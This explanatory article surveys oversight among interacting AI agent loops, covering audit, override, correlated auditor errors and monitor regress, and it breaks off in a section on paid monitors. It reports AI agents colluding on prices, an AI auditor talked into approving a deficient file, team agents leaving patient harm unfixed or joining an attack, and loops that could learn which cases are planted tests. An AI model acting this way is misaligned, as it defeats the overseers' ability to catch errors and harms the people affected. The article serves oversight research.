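# Oversight among interacting AI agent loops: auditing, override and evidence

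## What agent loops are and what it means for one to oversee another

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent loop is one or more agents that act, observe the result and act again, with little human prompting. Organisations now run several loops at once. One might write software, another might test it, and a third might rewrite the instructions that both follow. People cannot read everything these loops produce, so other loops do some of the checking. Oversight among loops covers the ways one loop, or a person in charge, can examine what another loop did, limit what it can do and reverse its decisions.

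### How a loop runs

Suppose a customer reports that the export button in a program does not work. Ordinary software called the harness gives the report to a language model, with written instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness applies it and runs the program's tests. Two tests fail, so the harness sends the error messages back to the model, which tries another edit. The cycle ends when it meets a stopping condition, which here means that the tests pass or the budget for the task runs out. The harness usually keeps a transcript, which is a record of the tool calls, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

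*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent only when it runs in this cycle with tools and memory, not when someone calls it once. The survey defines the harness as everything around the model, from its instructions and memory to its stopping rules, and notes that the agent can edit it. In many loops, the stopping rule is the first point where a check applies. Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, a keynote to software engineers, describes the cycle as investigate, implement, verify and repeat, and wants an independent check to decide when the work is done. If the model decides this itself, the loop can stop at a wrong answer and report success.

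Software companies already rely heavily on agents. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's stock-market filing, puts the September share above 90% of contributions. The two figures may measure different things, because the May figure covers only lines that went into production, and Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. Across the code-hosting platform GitHub, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests (proposals to change shared code), up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull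 Requests* (2026).

These figures measure who wrote the code, and a person may have steered the agent at every turn. They matter for oversight mainly because of the volume of code involved. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic reasonably warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but more lines still mean more work for reviewers. The company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

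### Loops that change themselves

A self-improving loop is an agent loop whose output changes part of the system that runs it, such as its instructions, tools, memory, evaluator or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A loop can get better at a task without being self-improving in this sense. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies loops by what each changes, and its scheme also fits software agents.

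An execution loop only carries out tasks. A robot that fumbles a cup and replans its grip does better within that task, but the improvement ends with the episode, leaving only a record of what happened. A capability-level update loop reads such records and changes what the robot uses next time. It may turn a successful run into a reusable skill, store a lesson from a failure in memory, or retrain the weights. A meta-level update loop changes the procedure that produces and selects those changes. It might adopt a rule to locate the faulty module before rewriting any instructions, or set a new threshold for accepting an edit.

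Zhou and colleagues write one round of improvement as

(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Here Θ stands for the weights, H for the harness, D for the store of recorded experience, and k for the round number. Φ is the improvement procedure, which proposes changes and decides which to keep. A capability-level update changes Θ or H but not Φ. A meta-level update changes Φ itself and, because Φ is one of its own inputs, can change the test Φ uses to accept changes. The scheme therefore also includes an evaluator that Φ can neither read nor modify.

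When a robot refits its success detector on new data, Zhou and colleagues do not count this as a meta-level update, however often it happens, because the robot is only running a procedure it already had. Changing that procedure and keeping the change for later rounds would count.

An overseer needs different tests for the two kinds of update. To check a capability-level update, the overseer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their scores. A new improvement procedure can't be scored directly, so Zhou and colleagues would judge it by the systems it produces. They would start the old and new procedures from the same system, with the same experience and budget, and see which produces the better successor. That takes at least one full round of improvement, and a company in a hurry may already be using the new procedure by then.

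Published examples of the fully recursive kind are scarce. Zhou and colleagues find no robot system that meets their definition, which also requires each new procedure to produce better improvements than the last. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues survey study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator while people audit the outcomes. They caution that their evidence is limited because outsiders can observe the leading AI companies' practice only through what those companies publish.

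### How loops affect one another

When an organisation runs more than one loop, errors can spread between them, most plainly when one loop uses another's output. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful for an automatic step, but the remaining bugs would still have passed to the next stage.

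One loop can also score or update another. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. If such a judge is too lenient, people who read its scores see an inflated success rate. The leniency does more damage when an update loop uses the scores to choose new instructions, because the loop will keep whichever instructions the judge scores highly, even if they don't improve the work.

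Loops that never exchange a message can still affect one another through a shared resource, such as a codebase, a budget or a set of notes. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked in parallel on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings as they went. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. This took 800 cumulative hours, and two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Sharing can spread mistakes as quickly as discoveries. In the robot scheme of Zhou and colleagues, the execution loop writes to the experience store and the update loops read from it, so a failed grasp recorded as a success can lead an update loop to accept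 a harmful change.

### Audit, constraint, override and evidence

In an audit, a party other than the loop examines what the loop did or changed and reaches a finding. The auditor can be another loop, a fixed program, an employee or an outside evaluator who works inside the company. A finding doesn't change anything by itself. That requires an override, which is the power to reject, replace, stop or undo what a loop has decided. A constraint is a limit that someone sets in advance on what a loop can do, such as a missing permission or a spending cap.

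Suppose an agent loop might delete a customer database. If it has no permission to delete, that constraint prevents the deletion whether or not anyone is watching. If it has permission, an auditor may discover the deletion, and an engineer with override power may restore a backup if one exists. Undoing is the least dependable form of override because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about robots, where returning to an earlier control policy does not repair a mechanical fault.

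Evidence is any record that bears on a finding and that someone other than the loop can check. Transcripts, test results and line-by-line comparisons of old and new instructions all qualify. A loop's statement that it ran the tests is only a claim, which the test program's output can support or refute. In Osmani's account, agents investigate, build and verify, then give the evidence to a human owner, who decides whether to ship. How much evidence a party needs depends on what it plans to do. Pausing a loop for ten minutes on a suspicion does little harm, but discarding a week of its work on the same suspicion may do a great deal.

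Live monitoring differs from audit in its timing. A monitor watches a run in progress and raises an alarm, perhaps early enough to prevent harm, but it can judge only from the run so far. An auditor examines finished work and can compare it with other work. An audit can still come before the work has consequences, as when a reviewer reads a finished code change before it is merged. A monitor also needs an override to act on its alarms. Zhou and colleagues note that failure predictors for robots give warnings but do not themselves enforce physical limits. One detector they describe, SAFE, has a statistical bound on false alarms during successful runs, under certain assumptions, but no guarantee that it will detect failures.

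Self-critique, in which a model reviews its own draft, is not an audit because no other party takes part. The evidence for it is also rather weak. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make answers worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, across nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less for faithfulness to the original. Self-critique still has some value when a draft must meet explicit requirements that the model can check, so it is a reasonable first pass before anyone else reviews the draft.

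### The three-loop company

A small software company might run three loops under one human owner. The build loop takes requests from a list and writes software. The review loop tests each proposed change and either passes it or blocks it from merging. Every night, the update loop reads the transcripts of the other two and rewrites their instructions. It keeps the new instructions if a larger share of the build loop's changes then passes review. The owner is responsible for whatever the company ships and can open any record, but in a normal week reads a summary.

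The build and review loops are each execution loops. Together with the update loop, they form a self-improving loop, because the update loop changes how the group works. The update loop makes a capability-level update when it rewrites the build loop's instructions. Rewriting the review loop's instructions is a meta-level update, because the review loop's verdicts determine which new instructions are kept.

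| Party | Can see | Can judge | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build loop | Verdicts on its own changes | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Review loop | Proposed changes and their test results | Build loop | Nobody | A build loop change, before it merges |
| Update loop | Transcripts of the build and review loops | Build and review loops | Instructions of the build and review loops | Nobody |
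| Owner | All records, but usually reads a summary | All three loops | All three loops | All three loops |

Changing a loop's instructions differs from override because it leaves the loop's past decisions in place. It can still be the greater power. The update loop cannot reject any of the review loop's verdicts, but it can instruct the review loop to stop looking for a whole class of bugs.

The questions for this company are who audits whom, who can override whom, and what evidence each of them needs. The review loop audits the build loop, and the update loop examines both, though only to raise a score. Only the owner audits the update loop. The owner could give that job to the review loop, but the review loop would then be auditing the update loop while taking its instructions from it.

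The review loop can override a change by rejecting it, and the owner can stop anything. No loop can stop the update loop, so bad instructions from Monday night stay in effect until the owner notices, which may be at the end of the week. The owner may also read them and not object. Osmani cites a Wharton study in which nearly three quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong.

Getting reliable evidence is the hardest part. If the share of changes that pass review climbs from 70% to 85% in a month, the build loop may be writing better code, or the update loop may have made the review loop more lenient, so that the company ships more bugs. The owner can't tell which from the pass rate alone and needs a record that the update loop neither writes nor selects, such as a count of the bugs that customers report after release.

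## Who audits whom: independence and the problem of auditing the auditor

The owner of the three-loop company cannot tell from the pass rate whether the code is improving or the review loop has become lenient. An obvious remedy is to add an auditor, and perhaps a second and a third. The argument that each extra auditor makes the company safer has five premises:

1. The auditor is competent, meaning that it can tell a bad change from a good one.
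2. Its errors differ from those of the loop it audits and of the other auditors.
3. It sees evidence that the audited loop did not select.
4. It reports what it finds.
5. Its report changes what happens.

An auditor can fail on any of these premises. If it reads only the build loop's summary, it will approve whatever the summary leaves out. If nobody has the power to act on its report, a bad change will ship even when the auditor catches it. The owner also cannot assume that agents will report on their peers. The second premise is the easiest to accept without checking, because two auditors will agree whether they are both correct or both making the same mistake.

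### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose three auditors each miss 20% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given bad change is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so on average 8 out of 1,000 bad changes get through.

Now suppose that 10% of bad changes are of a kind that none of the three auditors can recognise, perhaps because they all run the same model. Each auditor still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one in nine of the remaining bad changes (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The chance that all three miss a bad change is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%. Roughly 101 bad changes in 1,000 get through, more than twelve times as many as before, even though each auditor's own miss rate is unchanged. Two auditors together miss 11.1% of bad changes, three miss 10.1%, and adding more can never bring the figure below 10%.

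Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both cases. If two auditors wrongly accept bad work at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from shared error. For two auditors with the blind spot above, ρ is 0.44. Lowering it to 0.34 would cut their joint misses from 11.1% to 9.4%. Halving each auditor's miss rate, with ρ unchanged at 0.44, would cut joint misses to 5%.

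An auditor's accuracy can matter more than how different it is from the model it audits, and Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. They compared 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly.

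### How often auditors err together

Other measured correlations are close to the one in the example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ their average correlation. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

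Newer and more accurate models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate judges all appear to err where the key is wrong.

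Using models from different providers did not help in that test. The correlation between leading models was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 within one provider. An earlier and larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found more overlap between models from the same developer and among more accurate models. The leading models may have converged since then, though the two studies measure overlap differently. Hossain and colleagues got much more independence by pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, where the correlation was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, so greater independence can come with lower accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven models scored 91.5% by majority vote, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

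Coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of twenty requests, with each request building on the code left by the previous one. All ten agents failed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain. One reason errors coincide is that some requests are harder than others, but hard changes are also the ones for which an owner most needs a second opinion.

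### What makes one auditor different from another

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separates four ways an auditor can be independent: it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier review rounds, is not subordinate to the producer, or runs a different model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from its being different.

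Using a different source of evidence seems to matter more than using a different model family. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026), two model calls voted on proposed actions, some of them unsafe. The experiment varied whether the second call used another model family and whether it read from another data source. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both calls approved.

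| Second call | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model family | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut wrongful approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model cut them by about 11. The gain from changing the source was largest when the shared source was out of date. Two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals when both read the outdated source, but only 7.3% when one of them read the other source. When every source was degraded, they still approved 41.4%. These results suggest that the owner of the three-loop company would do better to have a second reviewer run its own tests than to have a different model read the same test results.

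An auditor that can read the original material may still lack this kind of independence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew conclusions from one shared feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge that could also read the feed reviewed their reports.

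### When the audited agent can answer back

An auditor can also lose its independence during the audit. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on 150 borderline cases in procurement, exceptions to access rules and disclosures about AI models. In each case an AI agent, the actor, had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. The actor submitted its file, and an AI auditor reached a private first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

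In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that did poorly for small-business customers. The auditor correctly objected that the file did not meet the policy's requirement. The actor conceded the gap but asked the auditor to accept certification with a disclosure and follow-up testing as reasonable. Across all cases in which the actor replied, the auditor moved from an objection to approval 12% of the time, although the actor had supplied no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. When the actor did not reply, none of 25 cases ended in a wrongful approval.

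If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in only 25 cases. The effect is still plausible, and the remaining failures are consistent with it. They all occurred in the disclosure cases, mostly where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so could address the exact point in doubt.

Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor that has objected to a requirement's lack of support should approve only after the actor supplies evidence for that requirement, or after the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The post acknowledges that this rule is strict, because a good argument about known facts can also be a legitimate reason to change a verdict. It also describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors reported less reliably when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. An AI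 auditor isn't paid, but somebody writes its instructions and decides what it sees. In the three-loop company, the update loop writes the review loop's instructions, so it has much the same influence over the review loop as a client has over an auditor it appoints.

### Chain, centre or ring

In a chain, each auditor checks the one before it. The review loop checks the build loop, and a second auditor checks the review loop's verdicts. However long the chain is, the last auditor goes unaudited. Later auditors also tend to work from earlier conclusions instead of the original work. Song describes a pilot with a chain of a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages merely agreed with the earlier conclusions when they could see them. Any auditor can also become lenient toward the loop it checks, for instance when the second auditor treats a verdict as settled because the review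 loop has usually been right.

A central auditor examines every loop directly, so it can notice things that no single link in a chain would see, such as a pass rate that jumped in the week the review instructions changed. But nobody audits the central auditor, and its blind spots become the whole company's. Mutual leniency is less likely because the audited loops do not judge the auditor in return, though they can still influence it through the explanations they send, as the actor did in the persuasion experiment.

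In a ring, every loop audits one other loop. For example, the review loop could audit the build loop, the update loop could audit the review loop, and the build loop could audit the update loop. But nobody audits the ring as a whole, and if all three loops run the same model, they can all miss a failure in their shared blind spot. Mutual leniency is also most likely in a ring, because each loop has some influence over its own auditor. The update loop keeps whichever instructions raise the pass rate, so a build loop that audited those instructions would be approving changes that make its own work pass more easily, even without any agreement between the two loops.

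Repeated auditing may also shift an auditor's standards without any such incentive. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave models reasoning that people had verified as correct and varied only what came earlier in the context. When the context included a completed audit and repair, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording. The models' threshold for flagging an error had risen, with no measurable change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Fewer false alarms is an improvement, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that the shift need not be harmful, but an auditor with a higher threshold will usually miss more real errors too. A company that uses a ring would be wise to start each audit in a fresh session.

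### Who audits the last auditor

Each of these arrangements leaves something unaudited, and adding another auditor leaves the new auditor unaudited. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the series never ends, but a society has a finite number of guards.

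Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too pessimistic, because many rules are fairly well enforced. Some are enforced without a guard, for example by spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, are honest and have the power to discipline others. Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, so elected supervisors have a reason to control the officials below them. Ambition can also help. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials, several of whom hoped for promotion, caught them in a sting.

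Hurwicz also proposes a ring of three guards. The first protects the treasure and checks on the third, the second checks on the first, and the third checks on the second. Hurwicz says this works if watching a guard makes that guard truthful, but this condition assumes most of what an owner would want to establish.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, replies that a ring of guards looks vulnerable to collusion, because guards indirectly control their own guards. The paper then proves that even an endless chain of new monitors fails, assuming that monitors have no ethical motives, sometimes miss wrongdoing, and can strike deals with their neighbours. A monitor who catches a predecessor in a false accusation can take a bribe to hide it. To prevent this, the reward for exposing the predecessor must be at least as large as the fine the predecessor would pay. But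 a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse without investigating, and only a still larger fine deters that. The next monitor's reward must then match the larger fine.

The rewards and fines therefore grow at every link. If a monitor who accuses without investigating has an 80% chance of being accused in turn, a reward of 100 requires a fine of at least 125. The next reward must then also be at least 125, and after ten links the reward exceeds 930. Under Strulovici's assumptions, nobody in the chain investigates truthfully if there is any ceiling on rewards.

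The theorem applies only partly to agent loops. Loops do not collect rewards and fines as Strulovici's monitors do, and a developer can try to train an auditor to be honest, which would make it something like an intervenor. The warning against adding more auditors of the same kind still applies. If two neighbouring loops both do better when a problem stays hidden, a third loop with the same incentives is a weak safeguard.

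*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a way to keep a monitor working without an endless series of further monitors. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. She has no time to check Bob, so she occasionally takes some money out in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot know which answer earns his wage unless he counts the money. Airport security officials do something similar when they superimpose images of bombs on an inspector's screen.

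The company's owner can do the same by slipping known bugs into the changes that the review loop tests. If every auditor gets the same bugs, the owner can also count how many they all miss, which directly tests the second premise. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The owner can't plant kinds of bugs they haven't thought of, however, and, as Rahman points out, the method fails if the monitored party tells the monitor which cases are tests. In the three-loop company, the update loop reads every transcript, so any sign in them that a bug was planted could end up in the review loop's instructions.

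Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that needs no known answers. The owner asks each auditor about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two auditors accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test misses the error, so it gives only a minimum for the errors they share.

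### Where the regress can stop

People usually propose ending the chain of auditors for agent loops with a human, a deterministic check or a measured outcome in the world. A human owner is accountable for what the company ships and has not been through the same training as the models. But an owner who only reads a loop's summary relies on evidence that the loop selected, so the audit is not independent. Opening a random sample of raw records each week would help, though the time this takes grows with the number of loops.

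A deterministic check, such as a fixed set of tests, is the closest equivalent to Hurwicz's tyre spikes, because the loop cannot change the result by arguing. Cuadron and Gupta found that even a crude check helps. Their ten coding agents, working alone, completed an average of 51% of the twenty-request chains. Completion rose to 59% when hidden tests ran after every request and an agent that failed was told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair its work. The agents' own tests had barely reduced their mistakes, and the models were right only 53% of the time when they reviewed finished code. However, the repairs raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke. Fixed tests also cover only what their author thought to test.

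A measured outcome, such as the number of bugs that customers report, does not depend on any auditor's opinion, but it arrives after the harm, and a single number can leave out a great deal. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), an AI agent worked on improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. It produced two serious candidates, which scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 on global accuracy, a difference within the noise. In the boreal forests, which do burn, the higher-scoring candidate lowered accuracy by 0.086 and the other by only 0.004. An agent that looked only at the overall score would have chosen the candidate that did much more damage to the model's accuracy in those forests.

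Srinivasan and Paragiri moved the decision out of the agent. A separate program launched the agent, waited for each evaluation to finish and sent a summary of the evidence, including results by region, to a second model acting as judge. On the judge's advice, the program could reject a candidate or reopen a run that the agent had declared finished. It rejected the higher-scoring candidate and accepted the other. In another run, it forced the agent to try more combinations, then certified that the original model should stay. For comparison, they also ran the agent without this program, under a demanding prompt that required regional checks. The agent found useful mechanisms but still worsened results in the boreal regions and tended to stop after one shallow pass.

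The clearest evidence comes from a single run, so it is too early to say how often an outside judge would change the result. The judge and the agent also both ran GPT-5.5. The judge held a separate position, viewed the evidence afresh and could change the outcome, but it shared any blind spots the model has about forests and fire.

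## Why agents in teams check one another less

The case for adding auditors assumes that an agent that sees a problem will report it, but people often don't when others are present. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander is less likely to help when somebody else could. Agents can behave similarly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents joined an attack that their peers had begun on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop it. A fairer test of the assumption would use agents that have legitimate work and a shared goal.

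### One agent against a team of nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how one agent and a team of nine agents running the same model did the same job. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who worked in a shared folder but could not message one another. Each arrangement ran about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

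One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. Of the 100 patients in the held-out test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide where to compromise.

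The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second job, the agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. The list was supposed to contain at most 5% misinformation and reach five million views. A full list could meet neither goal, because only 45 articles were sound and the 50 most popular had 4.3 million views in total. Here the safety score was the share of the list that was not misinformation. Teams scored lower than single agents, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models.

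When goals conflict, a lower safety score doesn't always mean a worse decision, because a program that treated every patient would score 100% on safety. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore take a single agent's choice as the standard and measure how far a team using the same model departs from it. This comparison is useful to a company that tests a model by itself and then deploys it in a team.

### Where the checking stopped

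The coders could fail to take responsibility for the whole program in two ways. A coder with one module to write might never run the finished program, so nobody would learn that it was sending sick patients home. Or a coder might see this happen and leave it alone because the fault was outside its module.

Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record, for each run, whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had discovered harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Sonnet had to support each yes with a quote from the transcript. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents, and were less likely to fix the harm they discovered. Some agents that took no action said another agent should deal with the problem. Others argued that it didn't need fixing, or finished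 their own task without mentioning it.

A regression on 1,054 runs then tested whether these lapses explained the gap. Let M₀ be the single agent's advantage over the team, and M₃ the advantage that remains after the regression accounts for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The share of the gap that the three behaviours explain is

(M₀ − M₃) / M₀ = (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher on safety than a team, but only 4 points higher when the runs compared had the same record of testing, discovery and fixing. Discovering harm was of little use by itself. Other things equal, runs with an attempted fix scored 36 points higher on safety, while runs in which agents discovered harm scored 18 points lower, presumably because a bad program contains more harm to discover.

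The 84% needs some caution because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so a third factor could have reduced both testing and safety. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in teams neglected the system as a whole there too, but most of the gap must have had some other cause.

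### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

Letting the agents talk to one another or review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat for all nine agents. They also tried requiring approval for each module from a separate reviewer, another coder or the project manager, then repeated these reviews with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The group chat recovered 54 of the 59 points on the sepsis job with Mythos Preview, but with Opus 4.6 the team did about 3 points worse with the chat than without it.

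Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work reliably either, nor did requiring coders to take any safety concern to the project manager. The second failure bears on the assumption about reporting, because these agents had an explicit duty to report and knew whom to tell. Such a duty does little if no agent runs the program and so none has a concern to report.

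Two other measures did better, especially together. In one, the project manager named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could edit any coder's files. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and gave it to every coder. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, for the five models together.

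| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead alone more than closed the gap on sepsis but barely changed it for the recommender. The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. On sepsis, the lead brought testing and fixing back to about the level of a single agent. The specification barely changed how often agents tested or discovered harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules.

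The researchers also tested the measures on teams writing consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from managing hospital costs to getting around sanctions. An earlier study published by Anthropic had found that teams of agents produce less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent, so companies have a reason to keep using teams. With Opus 4.1, teams again scored worse on ethics than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside its normal chain of delegation, raised the team's score above the single agent's. This evidence is weaker than a count of missed patients because another model graded the proposals, and most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents before the measures were added.

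The best remedy may depend on the task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages helped, and this constraint doesn't depend on a sense of responsibility.

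In the three-loop company, the review loop tests one proposed change at a time, so it could approve every change without ever running the whole product. The owner could make one loop responsible for the finished product and let it repair any part. Another party would then have to audit those repairs, because otherwise the loop would be approving its own work.

### Silence, collusion and conflict

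Agents can also fail to share information when nobody has divided up the work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each fact needed to identify the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

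People in groups also keep facts to themselves, or stop pressing them once the others seem to agree. If only one auditor has seen a failing test, it may do the same, and the group may then reach a verdict without that evidence. It would be safer for each auditor to write down its evidence before reading the others' verdicts.

Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game. Agents running two older models edited the same files, and many of their changes conflicted and never merged. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files, which probably gave them fewer chances to notice one another's mistakes. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. In some runs, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the others, but this made little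 difference. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment had a different job, since it was responsible for the finished system and could change it.

Agents can also cooperate too well. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without a channel also colluded, using the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. Cutting off messages between a loop and its auditor may therefore not stop them from settling into a pattern that suits both. Agents running the same model may not need to signal at all, because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch.

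### Ray's model of a paid monitor

Like Strulovici and Rahman, Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks what a monitor gains from doing its job well. In Ray's model, a system designer employs n agents and cannot see how hard each one works. The designer sees only an imperfect measure of their performance and rewards them according to it. Effort e costs an agent

C(e) = ½ce²

where c is lower for more efficient agents. Doubling the effort quadruples its cost.

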